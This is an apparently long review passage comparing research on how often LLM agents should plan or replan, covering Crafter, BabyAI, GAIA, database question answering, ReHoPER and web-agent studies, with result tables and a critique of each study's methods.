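Discouraging plans did not lower the agent's score, so a trained agent may be able to save tokens by planning less. The result also suggests that plans were no longer guiding the agent by the end of training. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a trained agent absorbs much of the strategy and no longer has to write it down. If so, the main benefit of plans may be what the model learns from them during training, and an agent facing an unfamiliar task would lack that experience.

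### Following a person's plans

In another test, a person wrote the plans and the model chose the actions, which separates the quality of the plan from the ability to carry it out. With a person's plans, the fully trained agent mined a diamond, which the paper treats as completing the game. No agent had done this on its own.

In the successful game, the person first told the agent to go east and look for iron. The next plans were to go north and then west to find a place for a table and a furnace, to place the two close together, and finally to make an iron pickaxe and collect the diamond to the east. Each plan covered many actions but had a clear end. In another game, a person guided the agent into a cave and had it seal itself in with a stone block for the night, which no agent had learned to do in training.

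When given such plans, the original 8B model often attempted invalid actions. The version trained only by imitation tended to ignore the person's instructions and repeat behavior copied from the teacher. When told to mine stone, for example, it might attack a nearby monster instead. After reinforcement learning, the agent followed new plans reliably.

Collecting the diamond shows that the trained agent could carry out better plans than its own, so the quality of its planning was limiting its performance. It isn't evidence about planning frequency, because the person decided both what to plan and when. One success also doesn't show how often the method works. The successful game came after about 20 attempts, and the researchers compared the best of 20 guided games with the best of 100 unguided ones.

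### Longer plans instead of more plans

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to plan during tasks closer to office work. Their agents solved mathematics and science problems, analyzed tables and searched the web. On each turn, the model first decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act directly. To make a new plan, it describes the current situation, proposes actions and predicts what each will lead to, a process they call simulative planning.

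Deng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,787 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.2, to which another model had added structured plans. They then used reinforcement learning, which lengthened the average plan by 22.8%, measured in planned steps. The share of turns with a plan rose only from 84.4% to 86.4%. They conclude that the model learned to plan further ahead rather than more often.

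The 2-point rise can mislead, because this model planned on most turns both before and after reinforcement learning. Even after training, about 71% of all turns had a single-step plan, and only 14.9% had a longer one, up from 5.3%. A plan step can cover several actions or part of one, so this isn't quite the same as planning at an interval of one, but it is much closer to that than to the gaps of 14 or more steps that the Crafter agent settled on.

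The difference may come from the tasks. A web search can return a page that changes what the agent should do next, while a step across a field in Crafter usually reveals little. The training examples also limited plans for web tasks to two steps, because the researchers considered search results too uncertain to predict further ahead. During reinforcement learning, plans grew least for web tasks (20.9%) and most for science problems (32.7%).

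Deng and colleagues also removed parts of the training examples to see what each contributed. They tested each version on 330 questions three times, before reinforcement learning:

| Training examples | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| A plan on every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| Plans without predicted results | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| Plans without ordinary reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
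| Ordinary reasoning without added plans | 65.3% | 3,844 |

Requiring a plan on every turn increased token use by 11% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, though the accuracy difference could be due to chance. The model that reasoned without any added plans was almost as accurate as the full version and used 22% fewer tokens. At this stage of training, the option to skip a plan saved some computation, but neither that option nor the plans themselves had a clear effect on accuracy.

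Removing ordinary reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. In the Crafter experiments, agents could reason in writing only on the steps when they planned. If ordinary reasoning matters so much more than structured plans, some of the apparent benefit of planning could well come from reasoning.

In a comparison that included reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the structured approach to plan selectively scored 56.2%. The same base model with ordinary reasoning scored 47.6% and used more tokens. But only the planning model had first learned from a stronger model's examples. When Deng and colleagues trained both kinds of model on examples derived from the same teacher, without reinforcement learning, those given structured examples scored 1.2 to 3.5 points higher. As in Crafter, good examples seem to account for much of the benefit.

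### How long earlier reasoning remains useful

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, measured more directly how long an agent's reasoning continues to help. They took successful attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at school science experiments and online shopping, deleted all reasoning after a certain turn, and had the model choose each later action again four times. Some reasoning was enough for only the next action, while other reasoning still led to the right actions several turns later. This supports the idea that a fixed interval will be too short at some moments and too long at others.

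Repeating this test for every turn would be slow, so the researchers found a faster one. They delete the reasoning at one turn and calculate how much less likely the model becomes to take its original actions. If the likelihood of the current action and every later one falls by no more than a set amount, they count the reasoning as unnecessary. Their training method, RACE, uses the faster test to teach a model which turns need reasoning.

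Cheng and colleagues compared RACE with a model trained by ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning, which was not taught to skip reasoning. The Crafter study lacks this comparison. Across four benchmarks, RACE used between 32.3% (science experiments) and 80.2% (shopping tasks) fewer reasoning tokens, with a comparable success rate. On AppWorld, it used 46.4% fewer.

These results show that a model can learn to skip a lot of thinking without doing worse. They provide less support for the idea that frequent thinking does harm. If it did, removing up to four-fifths of the reasoning tokens should have raised the success rate noticeably. However, the reasoning in RACE doesn't always involve a new plan, so an agent can think before every action and still avoid the changes of direction that Paglieri and colleagues blame for the losses in Crafter.

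## Planning once or before every tool call: question answering over data

In Crafter, a plan was a broad intention, such as finding iron to the east, and the agent still had to choose each move. An agent that answers questions from a database can write out every tool call before making the first one, because it knows what its tools do and the data stays the same while it works. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this full-horizon planning with single-step planning, which chooses one call at a time. Across four models and five sets of questions, the two methods were usually about equally accurate, but full-horizon planning typically needed less than half as many input tokens.

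The result fits some common advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends planning ahead for well-defined tasks with known tools, and working step by step when each result determines the next step. It warns that plans made in advance are brittle and that step-by-step agents can get stuck in loops. The experiment provides evidence on both warnings.

### When each planner uses feedback

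Both planners start from a question q. At step t, a single-step planner samples one action a from the model π, given the question and all earlier actions and observations (o):

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

A full-horizon planner samples the whole plan P from the question alone:

P = (a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(q)

Software then carries out the plan without consulting the planner. If action k fails, the planner writes a new plan P′ for the rest of the task:

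P′ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

At that point, the full-horizon planner has the same information a single-step planner would have, but it responds only to failures, while a single-step planner responds to every result.

Otani and colleagues suspected that full-horizon planning seems brittle mainly because many earlier experiments gave it no way to recover. They cited the 2025 paper *ReCAP* as one that tested it without replanning.

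### A question as a graph

One of the paper's examples asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Answering it takes four tool calls:

1. Look up Google.
2. Look up Instagram.
3. Find the parent company of the result of call 2.
4. Compare the number of employees at the companies from calls 1 and 3.

These calls form a graph, with an arrow from each call to any call that needs its result. The graph's depth is the number of calls in its longest chain. Here that chain is call 2, call 3 and call 4, so the depth is 3. The breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth, which here is 4/3. A breadth of 1 means a single chain, and a higher breadth means more branches for the agent to combine.

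A full-horizon planner can write call 3 before it knows the result of call 2, because the plan contains a placeholder that the software fills in later. It runs the model once, while a single-step planner runs it four times. Suppose the database stores staff numbers under "employee_counts", but the agent asks for "employees" and call 4 fails. Each planner then runs the model once more to correct the call, for a total of two runs with the full-horizon planner and five with the single-step planner.

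### The design of the comparison

Four of the question sets (KQA Pro, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ) use knowledge bases, which store facts about people, places and things and the relations between them. The agent had 27 tools for the 929 questions taken from KQA Pro and seven for the 1,115 taken from the other three sets. The fifth set had 1,000 tasks, each made up of one to five questions from HotpotQA, which asks about facts in Wikipedia. For these, the agent had one tool for searching and another for reasoning.

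The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash. Each answered every question three times with each method, and another model judged the answers. The starting prompts were the same, except that one asked for "the entire plan" and the other for "one action at a time". Both included ten solved examples of similar questions. Agents could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures.

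This comparison isolates the effect of planning frequency better than the one in Crafter, where agents could reason in writing only on the steps when they planned. However, it covers only planning once and planning before every tool call, not the intervals in between.

### Accuracy and tokens

In each cell, the first number is the accuracy with full-horizon planning and the second is the accuracy with single-step planning.

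| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4% / 80.6% | 90.1% / 91.2% | 83.4% / 84.8% | 90.8% / 87.0% |
| GrailQA | 72.5% / 72.6% | 80.4% / 78.2% | 72.2% / 74.0% | 84.5% / 69.1% |
| WebQSP | 75.1% / 72.9% | 77.1% / 75.9% | 78.0% / 78.4% | 81.5% / 79.9% |
| GraphQ | 53.5% / 54.0% | 70.4% / 70.2% | 62.0% / 59.4% | 74.9% / 57.7% |
| HotpotQA | 57.2% / 60.4% | 60.5% / 59.3% | 51.7% / 61.5% | 54.5% / 51.9% |

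The difference was less than 4 points in 17 of the 20 cells. Excluding Gemini's results, single-step planning was ahead by an average of 0.6 points, which is practically a tie.

The three large differences favor different methods. Gemini scored 15 points higher with full-horizon planning on GrailQA and 17 points higher on GraphQ, while Qwen scored almost 10 points higher with single-step planning on HotpotQA. With 1,000 tasks, Qwen's difference is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Otani and colleagues analyze Gemini's losses in detail but not Qwen's.

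Single-step planners read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many tokens as full-horizon planners, with a median of about 2.5. The gap was widest on KQA Pro, because a single-step planner has to reread the descriptions of all 27 tools before every call. There, Gemini read about 77,900 tokens per question with single-step planning and 16,400 with full-horizon planning. Full-horizon planning may save proportionally less money if the harness reuses the computation for these unchanging descriptions.

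The results for output tokens are less clear. GPT-5-mini wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as many with single-step planning as with full-horizon planning, because it reasons again before each call. The paper reports the same pattern for Gemini, but its table shows that Gemini wrote more with full-horizon planning on all five sets. Gemini's counts probably exclude its hidden reasoning, since they are only a few hundred tokens per question on most sets. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen also wrote more with full-horizon planning, but their output was small compared with their input.

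### Harder questions and unreliable tools

Single-step planning might be expected to do better on complicated questions, where a long plan has more places to go wrong. Otani and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂b + β₃x + β₄dx + β₅bx + controls

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and d and b are the question's depth and breadth, measured in standard deviations from the average. The variable x is 1 for single-step planning and 0 for full-horizon planning. So β₁ measures how much an increase in depth hurts a full-horizon planner, and β₄ measures how much more or less it hurts a single-step planner.

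For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, β₁ was −0.646 and β₄ was −0.238. If both planners have an 80% chance of answering a question of average depth correctly (odds of 4 to 1), one standard deviation of extra depth multiplies the full-horizon planner's odds by e^(−0.646), or 0.52, and lowers its chance to about 68%. It multiplies the single-step planner's odds by e^(−0.646 − 0.238), or 0.41, and lowers its chance to about 62%.

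The researchers grouped GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ, which gave 12 combinations of model and question type. Greater depth significantly lowered accuracy in all 12. It hurt single-step planning significantly more than planning once in two of them and significantly less in none. Greater breadth hurt single-step planning more in four combinations and less in one. This is good evidence against the idea that step-by-step planning handles complexity better, at least at this scale. The longest group of KQA Pro questions starts at only ten tool calls, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds.

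The paper also claims no statistical evidence of an advantage for single-step planning. This claim is too strong, because the regression for questions of average depth and breadth shows a significant advantage for single-step planning in three of the 12 combinations and a significant disadvantage in three others. Neither method is better overall, but the choice can matter for a particular model.

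In another test, the researchers made the tools less reliable. The knowledge-base tools, which normally accept a term close to one in the database, required exact terms, and the HotpotQA search tool read one passage instead of the usual ten. Excluding Gemini, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points with full-horizon planning and 3.3 points with single-step planning. Weaker retrieval hurt these agents, as it did on BrowseComp-Plus, but single-step planning did not generally protect them.

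Individual models again differed on HotpotQA. Gemini lost 19.0 points with single-step planning and 6.5 with full-horizon planning. GPT-5-mini gained 1.4 points with single-step planning and lost 6.7 with full-horizon planning.

### Repeated tool calls

Gemini often repeated calls that had failed. On HotpotQA with the weaker search tool, it repeated at least one call with identical arguments in 66.9% of single-step runs and 13.9% of full-horizon runs. With the normal search tool, the figures were 45.5% and 5.9%.

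One task was to find which of two directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and film producer. The search for John Schlesinger found a passage about Richard Schlesinger and returned an error. The single-step agent reworded its query twice, got an error each time, and then sent the last version again. At its fifth step, still not having looked up Albert, it wrote that it was "now starting to investigate John Schlesinger", as if the earlier searches had not happened.

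The full-horizon agent got the same error, but it had to write a plan for the rest of the task each time. It moved on to Albert, then returned to Schlesinger with a query describing him as an English film director. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to plan all the way to the answer discourages an agent from retrying the same local step.

The prompts may also have contributed to this difference. After a failure, the full-horizon agent received an instruction not to repeat any step it had already taken, and a suggestion to change the arguments or try another tool. The single-step agent's prompt had no such instruction, although both agents received an error message with instructions to try a different question or tool. Adding the same instruction to the single-step prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the planning method.

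Single-step planning doesn't make every model repeat calls more often. Qwen rarely repeated calls, and on four of the five sets it did so slightly more often with full-horizon planning. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of its single-step HotpotQA runs and 6.3% of its full-horizon runs. Its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with single-step planning, so the repeated calls mostly wasted tokens.

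### Wrong results that look valid

On-failure replanning works only if the agent can tell that something has failed. Suppose the search for Instagram's parent company returns the wrong company. That company also has employees, so the comparison runs normally and the agent answers without replanning. A single-step planner would read the name before continuing and might notice the mistake. The test with unreliable tools doesn't cover this case well, because it mainly made tools return empty results, which trigger replanning.

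*VReAct* (2026), a pilot study, tested agents that could divide a question into subtasks and check each answer before continuing. Only one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. In one failed chain of subtasks, every answer passed the checks because it was of the right type and had support in a source, but the answers did not combine into a correct result.

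The pilot is weak evidence against planning ahead in general. It was very small, and several runs used the same question. Its plans also split a 12-step limit among up to four subtasks, leaving each only enough steps to search, read and finish. A larger benchmark, *PlanBench-XL*, includes blocked and misleading tools to test whether agents notice such problems and replan.

Other parts of Otani and colleagues' design also made planning ahead easier. The ten solved examples in each prompt showed the agent how to answer similar questions, much like the experience memories tested on AppWorld. An agent doing an unfamiliar job would not have such examples. They also removed some HotpotQA questions in which an intermediate step has many answers, such as every player on a team. Such questions are hard to plan for because the agent doesn't know how many later calls it will need.

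The models also wrote their tool calls as structured text, because their native tool-calling interfaces can't run a complete plan of this kind. This kept the comparison even, but a model trained to use its own interface might make fewer repeated calls there. All four models are also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with stable data, and say that single-step planning may still be better for exploration. In their survey, Chen and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

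### Replanning after every answer

*ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026), published in October, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its method makes a new plan after every step and outperforms a fixed plan. The name stands for Receding-Horizon Planning for Enhanced Reasoning, after receding-horizon control, an engineering technique in which a controller plans several moves ahead, makes only the first, and then plans again.

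ReHoPER uses no tools. The model breaks a problem into smaller questions and answers them itself:

1. The model writes a list of questions that should lead to the final answer.
2. The software picks the first one that the model has not already asked and discards the rest.
3. The model answers that question.
4. It predicts the final answer from everything it has worked out so far.
5. It writes a new list, and the process repeats up to ten times.

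The software runs this process six times for each problem, with some randomness so that the model follows different paths. This produces up to 61 predictions, one at the start and up to ten from each path, and the most common one becomes the final answer.

In one test, the model had to join the second-to-last letters of the words "Zoe Brock Clark Sanders". On one path, it reached the correct answer, "ocrr", in six questions. It asked for the list of words, then the second-to-last letter of each, then the combined result.

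### Gains and running time

The main baseline was self-consistency, which takes the most common of 61 independent answers. The researchers tested ReHoPER and self-consistency with three prompts: one with no added instruction, one that begins the answer with "Let's think step by step", and one that makes the model write a plan before solving the problem. ReHoPER's average gains were 5.8, 8.4 and 6.4 points, respectively.

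The letter puzzles account for much of this improvement. When the prompt asked for a plan first, the average gain was 10.0 points on the puzzles, 2.3 on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, and 2.1 on MuSR, which asks about clues scattered through long stories. The gains also depended heavily on the model. These are average scores across eight test sets with no added instruction:

| Model | Self-consistency | ReHoPER |
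|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Mistral Small | 49.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.9% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | 54.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 61.5% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 79.1% | 80.2% |

The two models that reason at length by default, gpt-oss and Qwen3 with thinking on, gained almost nothing from ReHoPER. They gained more with the other prompts, but mainly because those prompts lowered their baseline scores. On puzzles that ask for the second-to-last letters of four words, gpt-oss scored 95.2% with no added instruction and 40.0% when it had to begin with a plan. ReHoPER brought it back to 94.0%. The method may therefore help current reasoning models little, since they can already break a problem into steps.

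Ahmadnia and Caragea report running times rather than token counts. Each ReHoPER step needs three model calls, and a problem can take up to 181. On the letter puzzles, ReHoPER took about 1.3 to 4.3 times as long as self-consistency, with the largest increases for Llama 3.1 70B. On the four-word puzzles with second-to-last letters, that model took 2 hours 11 minutes with self-consistency and 7 hours 56 minutes with ReHoPER, while its accuracy, averaged over the three prompts, rose from 32.5% to 79.3%.

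In a control run, self-consistency used 181 answers instead of 61, to match ReHoPER's number of calls. Llama then took 6 hours 23 minutes and scored only 35.1%, so ReHoPER's gain did not come simply from running the model more often.

### How much replanning adds

Two ablations help separate the effects of replanning and looking ahead. In one, the model wrote its list once and answered the questions in order. In the other, it chose one question at a time without writing a list. These are the average scores on the murder mysteries in MuSR, MoreHopQA and the four-word puzzles with second-to-last letters:

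| Version | No added instruction | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 59.0% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| One question at a time | 60.8% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| ReHoPER | 62.7% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

ReHoPER beat the fixed list by 3 to 4 points, but it also generated more questions. On the letter puzzles, the fixed list averaged 3.9 questions per path and ReHoPER averaged 7.3. The "Zoe Brock Clark Sanders" path needed six, so a fixed list may often have ended before the model had found every letter. On the murder mysteries, where both versions used between nine and ten questions, ReHoPER's lead was only 0.2 to 1.5 points. Much of its advantage may therefore come from continuing to generate questions after a fixed list would have run out. Ahmadnia and Caragea acknowledge that the ablations also changed how the software chose questions and when it stopped.

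The study measured how often replanning changed the next question by comparing the second question on each list with the one the model asked next. In the murder mysteries, the two differed more than 90% of the time for all seven models. In MoreHopQA, they differed between about 65% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and step. The rates varied more in the puzzles. Phi-4 changed its next question in 33% of cases after the first step, in 5% to 8% after each of the next three, and in about 80% after the fifth. These figures appear to include any change in wording, so they probably overstate how often the model changed its approach.

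Frequent plan changes did not go with large gains. In the murder mysteries, replanning changed the plan for nearly every question but hardly improved the scores. On the puzzles, Phi-4 mostly kept to its plan once it had started on the words, yet without an added instruction it scored 54.0% with ReHoPER, compared with 20.8% with a fixed list.

Replanning after every step can also leave a mistake in place. In one puzzle, the words were "Dan Rudy Kash Yolanda" and the correct answer was "adsd". On one path, the model used four of its ten questions to ask about the lengths of the words. It phrased the question differently each time, so the software's check for repeated questions did not catch it. The model then got the letters for "Kash" and "Yolanda" wrong, never went back to them, and answered "adan". Replanning did not help because the wrong letters looked as valid as the right ones.

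### Whether the two findings conflict

The two results are mostly compatible, because Otani and colleagues' full-horizon planner could rewrite its plan after a failure, while ReHoPER's fixed list never changed. Both studies are consistent with the view that a plan needs some means of revision.

The tasks also provide different kinds of feedback. A database tool can report that a search found nothing, but a model answering its own questions rarely gets an error message, so a failure trigger would rarely activate. Results also affect the plan differently. Learning the name of Instagram's parent company fills a gap in the plan without changing the remaining steps, while learning that a suspect in a murder mystery has an alibi can change which question to ask next. *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that fixed plans cause some of the failures it reports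 when models spend more computation on reasoning.

Both studies also found that choosing one step at a time can lead to repetition. In ReHoPER's one-question-at-a-time version, an average MoreHopQA path had only 5.8 distinct questions out of ten, even though the prompt told the model not to repeat itself. This version always asked ten questions, so some repetition was likely once the useful questions ran out. Still, the result makes it less likely that the instruction against repetition explains the whole gap in Gemini's repeated calls.

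An agent with tools could also plan the whole remaining task and revise that plan after every result. In *ReCAP*, the agent lists all its subtasks, carries out the first and then refines the rest. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues for a similar design, on the grounds that agents that choose each step by its immediate appeal have trouble undoing early mistakes. Otani and colleagues did not test such an agent. Doing so on their questions would show whether the extra tokens bring any benefit over replanning only after failures, especially when tools return wrong results that look valid.

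## Where replanning at every step did best: BabyAI, with tests on GAIA and the web

In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to revise the rest of its plan after every action, and tested it in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, doors and objects. The model scored 68.2 when it revised after every action, 62.6 after every two and 53.3 after every five. This looks like the opposite of the Crafter result, where a larger model did best with a new plan every four steps. The difference may be partly because the PilotRL model was trained only with plans that were one action old.

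### How the planner guides the executor

One model plays two roles. As the planner, it writes a list of recommended actions, and as the executor, it reads the list and chooses what to do. After each action, the planner updates the list:

pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t − 1) for i ≤ t

pᵢ(t) ~ π(G, C(t), P(t − 1), i) for i > t

Here pᵢ(t) is step i of the plan after t actions, G is the task, C(t) is the record of actions and observations so far, P(t − 1) is the previous plan and π is the model. The model can change only the steps the agent hasn't yet carried out. For each update, it writes several candidate plans and picks one.

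BabyAI (2019) has 40 kinds of instruction, such as going to an object or opening a locked door with a key of the same color. The agent reads a short description of what is in front of it. It can turn, move one square, or go straight to an object it can see.

In one task, the agent had to reach a red ball four squares ahead and three to the right. A ReAct agent, which had no plan, turned right and lost sight of the ball. It then walked four squares instead of three, turned back and forth looking for the ball, and needed 14 actions in all. The PilotRL agent first wrote a six-step plan: turn right, move forward three times, turn left, and go to the ball. It followed the plan exactly and finished in six actions.

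The plan helped the agent keep count of the squares. But the plan was right from the start, so the agent would have done just as well without ever updating it. The example supports having a plan but provides no evidence on how often to revise one.

Training had three stages. In the first, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the plans, and the small model earned rewards for following them. In the second, the small model wrote its own plans and earned rewards for their quality, which DeepSeek-V3 judged. The last stage rewarded only correct formatting and finishing the task efficiently. The practice tasks came from four other environments, including the household simulation ALFWorld and the word game Wordle, so the model had not trained on BabyAI.

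### The interval test

Lu and colleagues ran the test on their trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. The BabyAI test set has 400 tasks.

| Planning interval | Score | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 68.24 | 15.8 |
| Every 2 actions | 62.57 | 18.2 |
| Every 5 actions | 53.28 | 24.5 |

From the first row to the last, the score falls by 14.96 points on a 100-point scale, or about 22% of the original score, though the paper describes this as a 14.96% drop in success. If individual task scores have a standard deviation of 30, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 2 points. Chance is then very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, and unlikely, though less so, to explain the 5.7-point gap between the first two settings.

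The score may reflect how directly the agent finished tasks as well as whether it finished them. The table calls it a success rate, but the same 68.24 appears in the paper's main results, where DeepSeek-V3 marks each attempt from 0 to 100. Under its instructions, an attempt that finishes the task directly earns at least 90, one that finishes after detours earns 70 to 89, and one that fails usually earns less. An agent whose marks fell from 95 to 80 because it took longer routes would lose 15 points without failing any more tasks. The score and the number of actions are therefore not independent evidence, and the number of additional failures is unknown.

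Human checkers agreed with the judge on all 30 BabyAI attempts they sampled from this model. This suggests the judge's marks are reliable, but it doesn't distinguish failures from detours.

Even so, 24.5 actions instead of 15.8 is a large difference, and it conflicts with the idea that frequent replanning makes an agent wander. Agents that planned at every step backtracked the most in the graph searches that Paglieri and colleagues ran alongside Crafter, but in BabyAI the agent that replanned at every step took the shortest routes.

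Replanning at every step still took more planning overall, even though the routes were shorter. At the average lengths in the table, the agent updated its plan about 16 times per task at an interval of one and 5 times at an interval of five, and each update involved several candidates. Lu and colleagues report that on complex tasks their method used about 450 tokens per task, compared with 560 for ReAct. If those tasks also took about 16 actions, that would be 28 tokens per action, roughly enough for one thought and one action from the red-ball example but not for a new plan each time. The token counts therefore probably omit most of the planning. They also come from a different model than the interval test.

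### Practice with fresh plans

Throughout training, the model received an updated plan before every action, and the first stage also rewarded it for following the plan's current step. It had no reason to learn when not to follow a plan, because a plan that no longer fitted the situation would be replaced before the next action. When the plan was updated only every five actions, the model had to act on plans up to four actions old.

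The form of the plans makes this worse, because each step recommends one action and the executor looks up the step that matches its position in the task. Suppose the plan says to move forward three times and then turn left, but the agent starts with an unnecessary turn. Every later step is then off by one, and an executor that follows the plan will turn left a square too early. Updating the plan right after the mistake fixes the numbering. If the next update is four actions away, all four actions can be wrong.

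One comparison suggests that following old plans did some harm. The same base model, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without plans, scored 59.74 on BabyAI, 6.5 points more than the planning model scored when it updated its plan every five actions. If old plans were merely unhelpful, the executor could have ignored them and done about as well as the model without plans. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that the executor was following bad instructions.

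A fair test would train one model at each interval and test each model at all three. If each model did best at the interval it was trained on, the result in the table would mostly reflect familiarity. If all of them did best when planning before every action, the advantage of fresh plans would be real. It would take less training to vary the interval within a single model's training data, as Paglieri and colleagues did in the games their small model imitated.

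Results from untrained models avoid this problem. On BabyAI, switching from ReAct to PilotRL's prompts, which have the model plan before every action, raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.4 to 54.5, of Qwen2.5-7B from 44.1 to 47.9, and of Qwen3-8B from 54.4 to 55.7. So planning before every action can help a model that wasn't trained to do it. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, which can already reason at some length. The planning agent also used more computation than the ReAct agent, and these comparisons don't show whether planning every two or five actions would have helped as much.

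### Three intervals on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions that require general-purpose assistants to search the web, read pages and combine what they find. *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) used it to measure which parts of an agent are worth their cost. The agent wrote a plan before it started, followed it in ReAct style, and replanned after every one, two or four steps, up to a limit of 12 steps in total. The model appears to have been GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, since the results for replanning after every step are identical to those the paper lists for that model.

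| Planning interval | Correct answers | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 69.8% | 50.0% | 30.8% | 243,000 | $0.705 |
| 2 | 57.6% | 71.7% | 57.0% | 30.8% | 272,000 | $0.834 |
| 4 | 53.3% | 66.0% | 52.3% | 30.8% | 249,000 | $0.772 |

These percentages are consistent with 88, 95 and 88 correct answers out of 165 questions. The seven-question lead at an interval of two is less than one standard error, so it is very weak evidence that this interval works best. On the hardest questions, the agent got eight right at every interval.

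This design has an advantage over the Crafter experiments because the agent reasoned in writing at every step, regardless of how often it planned. With reasoning the same in every condition, planning four times as often made no noticeable difference, though a larger test might find a difference of a few points in either direction.

More surprisingly, planning less often saved no tokens. An agent that uses all 12 steps writes 12 plans at an interval of one and three at an interval of four, but token use was slightly higher at four. Most of the tokens probably went to web pages and the growing record of the task, which the agent has to read whether it plans or not. The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts, because elsewhere the paper gives a different cost, $0.521 per question, for the same setup at an interval of one, with the same accuracy and token count.

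Other changes to the same agent mattered more. Cutting the step limit from 12 to 8 reduced token use by 30% and lost only one correct answer, though a limit of 4 lost 19. Adding Bing, Baidu and DuckDuckGo to an agent that had searched only Google and Wikipedia raised the number of correct answers from 88 to 98 and slightly reduced token use. That gain could also be chance, but it is larger than any gain from changing the planning interval. These results suggest that developers with a limited budget should work on search and on when the agent stops before adjusting how often it plans.

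### What a failed attempt reveals on the web

An agent planning a task on an unfamiliar website has to guess what the site contains. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied what happens when an agent fails and then writes a new plan using what it has learned. They scored the plan and the actions separately. Their main model was GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025.

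One task was to find the deals available at Great Escape, an amusement park run by Six Flags. The reference plan was to go to the park's page, then to its ticket store. The model planned to open the deals section of the main site, select the park and read off the deals. It first opened the deals page of a different park, Great Adventure, then moved to a page listing all the parks and tried to choose Great Escape from a menu. That failed, so it opened the menu and tried again, but failed twice more.

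The agent could not have learned from the homepage that its attempts to use this menu would fail, however much it replanned before the first click. After the first attempt it had that information, and a sensible new plan would avoid the menu and go directly to the park's own page.

The reference plans come from checkpoints that annotators had marked for each task. A model turned the checkpoints into steps, which the researchers then corrected. The study compared the reference plans with two kinds of model-written plan, one in plain language and the other in PDDL, a formal planning language that gives each step conditions and effects.

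| Comparison with the reference plan | Plain language, first plan | Plain language, new plan | PDDL, first plan | PDDL, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference steps with an exact match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Reference steps split into smaller ones | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Model's steps with no counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

By this measure, replanning made both kinds of plan worse. But Aghzal and colleagues report that the agent completed a significantly higher share of its subgoals with the new plans, and that one round of replanning substantially raised its overall success rate.

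The two findings are compatible because a plan can work on the actual site without closely resembling the reference plan. A reference plan describes one good route, and an agent that finds part of it blocked should leave that route, even though its plan will then match the reference less well. A plan written after exploring can also break a broad step into specific ones for the controls the agent has seen.

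The replanning instructions probably lowered the match as well, because a model that judged its first plan worth keeping was supposed to list only the remaining steps. Any reference step the agent had already completed would then be missing from the new plan. This fits the PDDL results, where the share of missing reference steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5% while the share of plan steps with no counterpart in the reference did not change.

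The rise in completed subgoals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because smaller subgoals are easier to complete. The higher overall success rate is better evidence, but replanning also gave the agent more time on the task. Separating the effect of replanning from the effect of extra time would require a condition in which the agent tries its old plan again. Another language model judged success, and it agreed with a human check in 43 of 50 cases.

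An agent that can't operate a menu will often fail even with a good plan. Given the reference plans, GPT-5-nano still succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, as did 41.2% of Gemini's. Gemini also gained the least from replanning.

### Why the best interval differs

Model size can't explain the difference between BabyAI and Crafter, because Llama-3.1-8B was tested on both. Without special training, the model did worse with frequent planning in Crafter and better with it in BabyAI.

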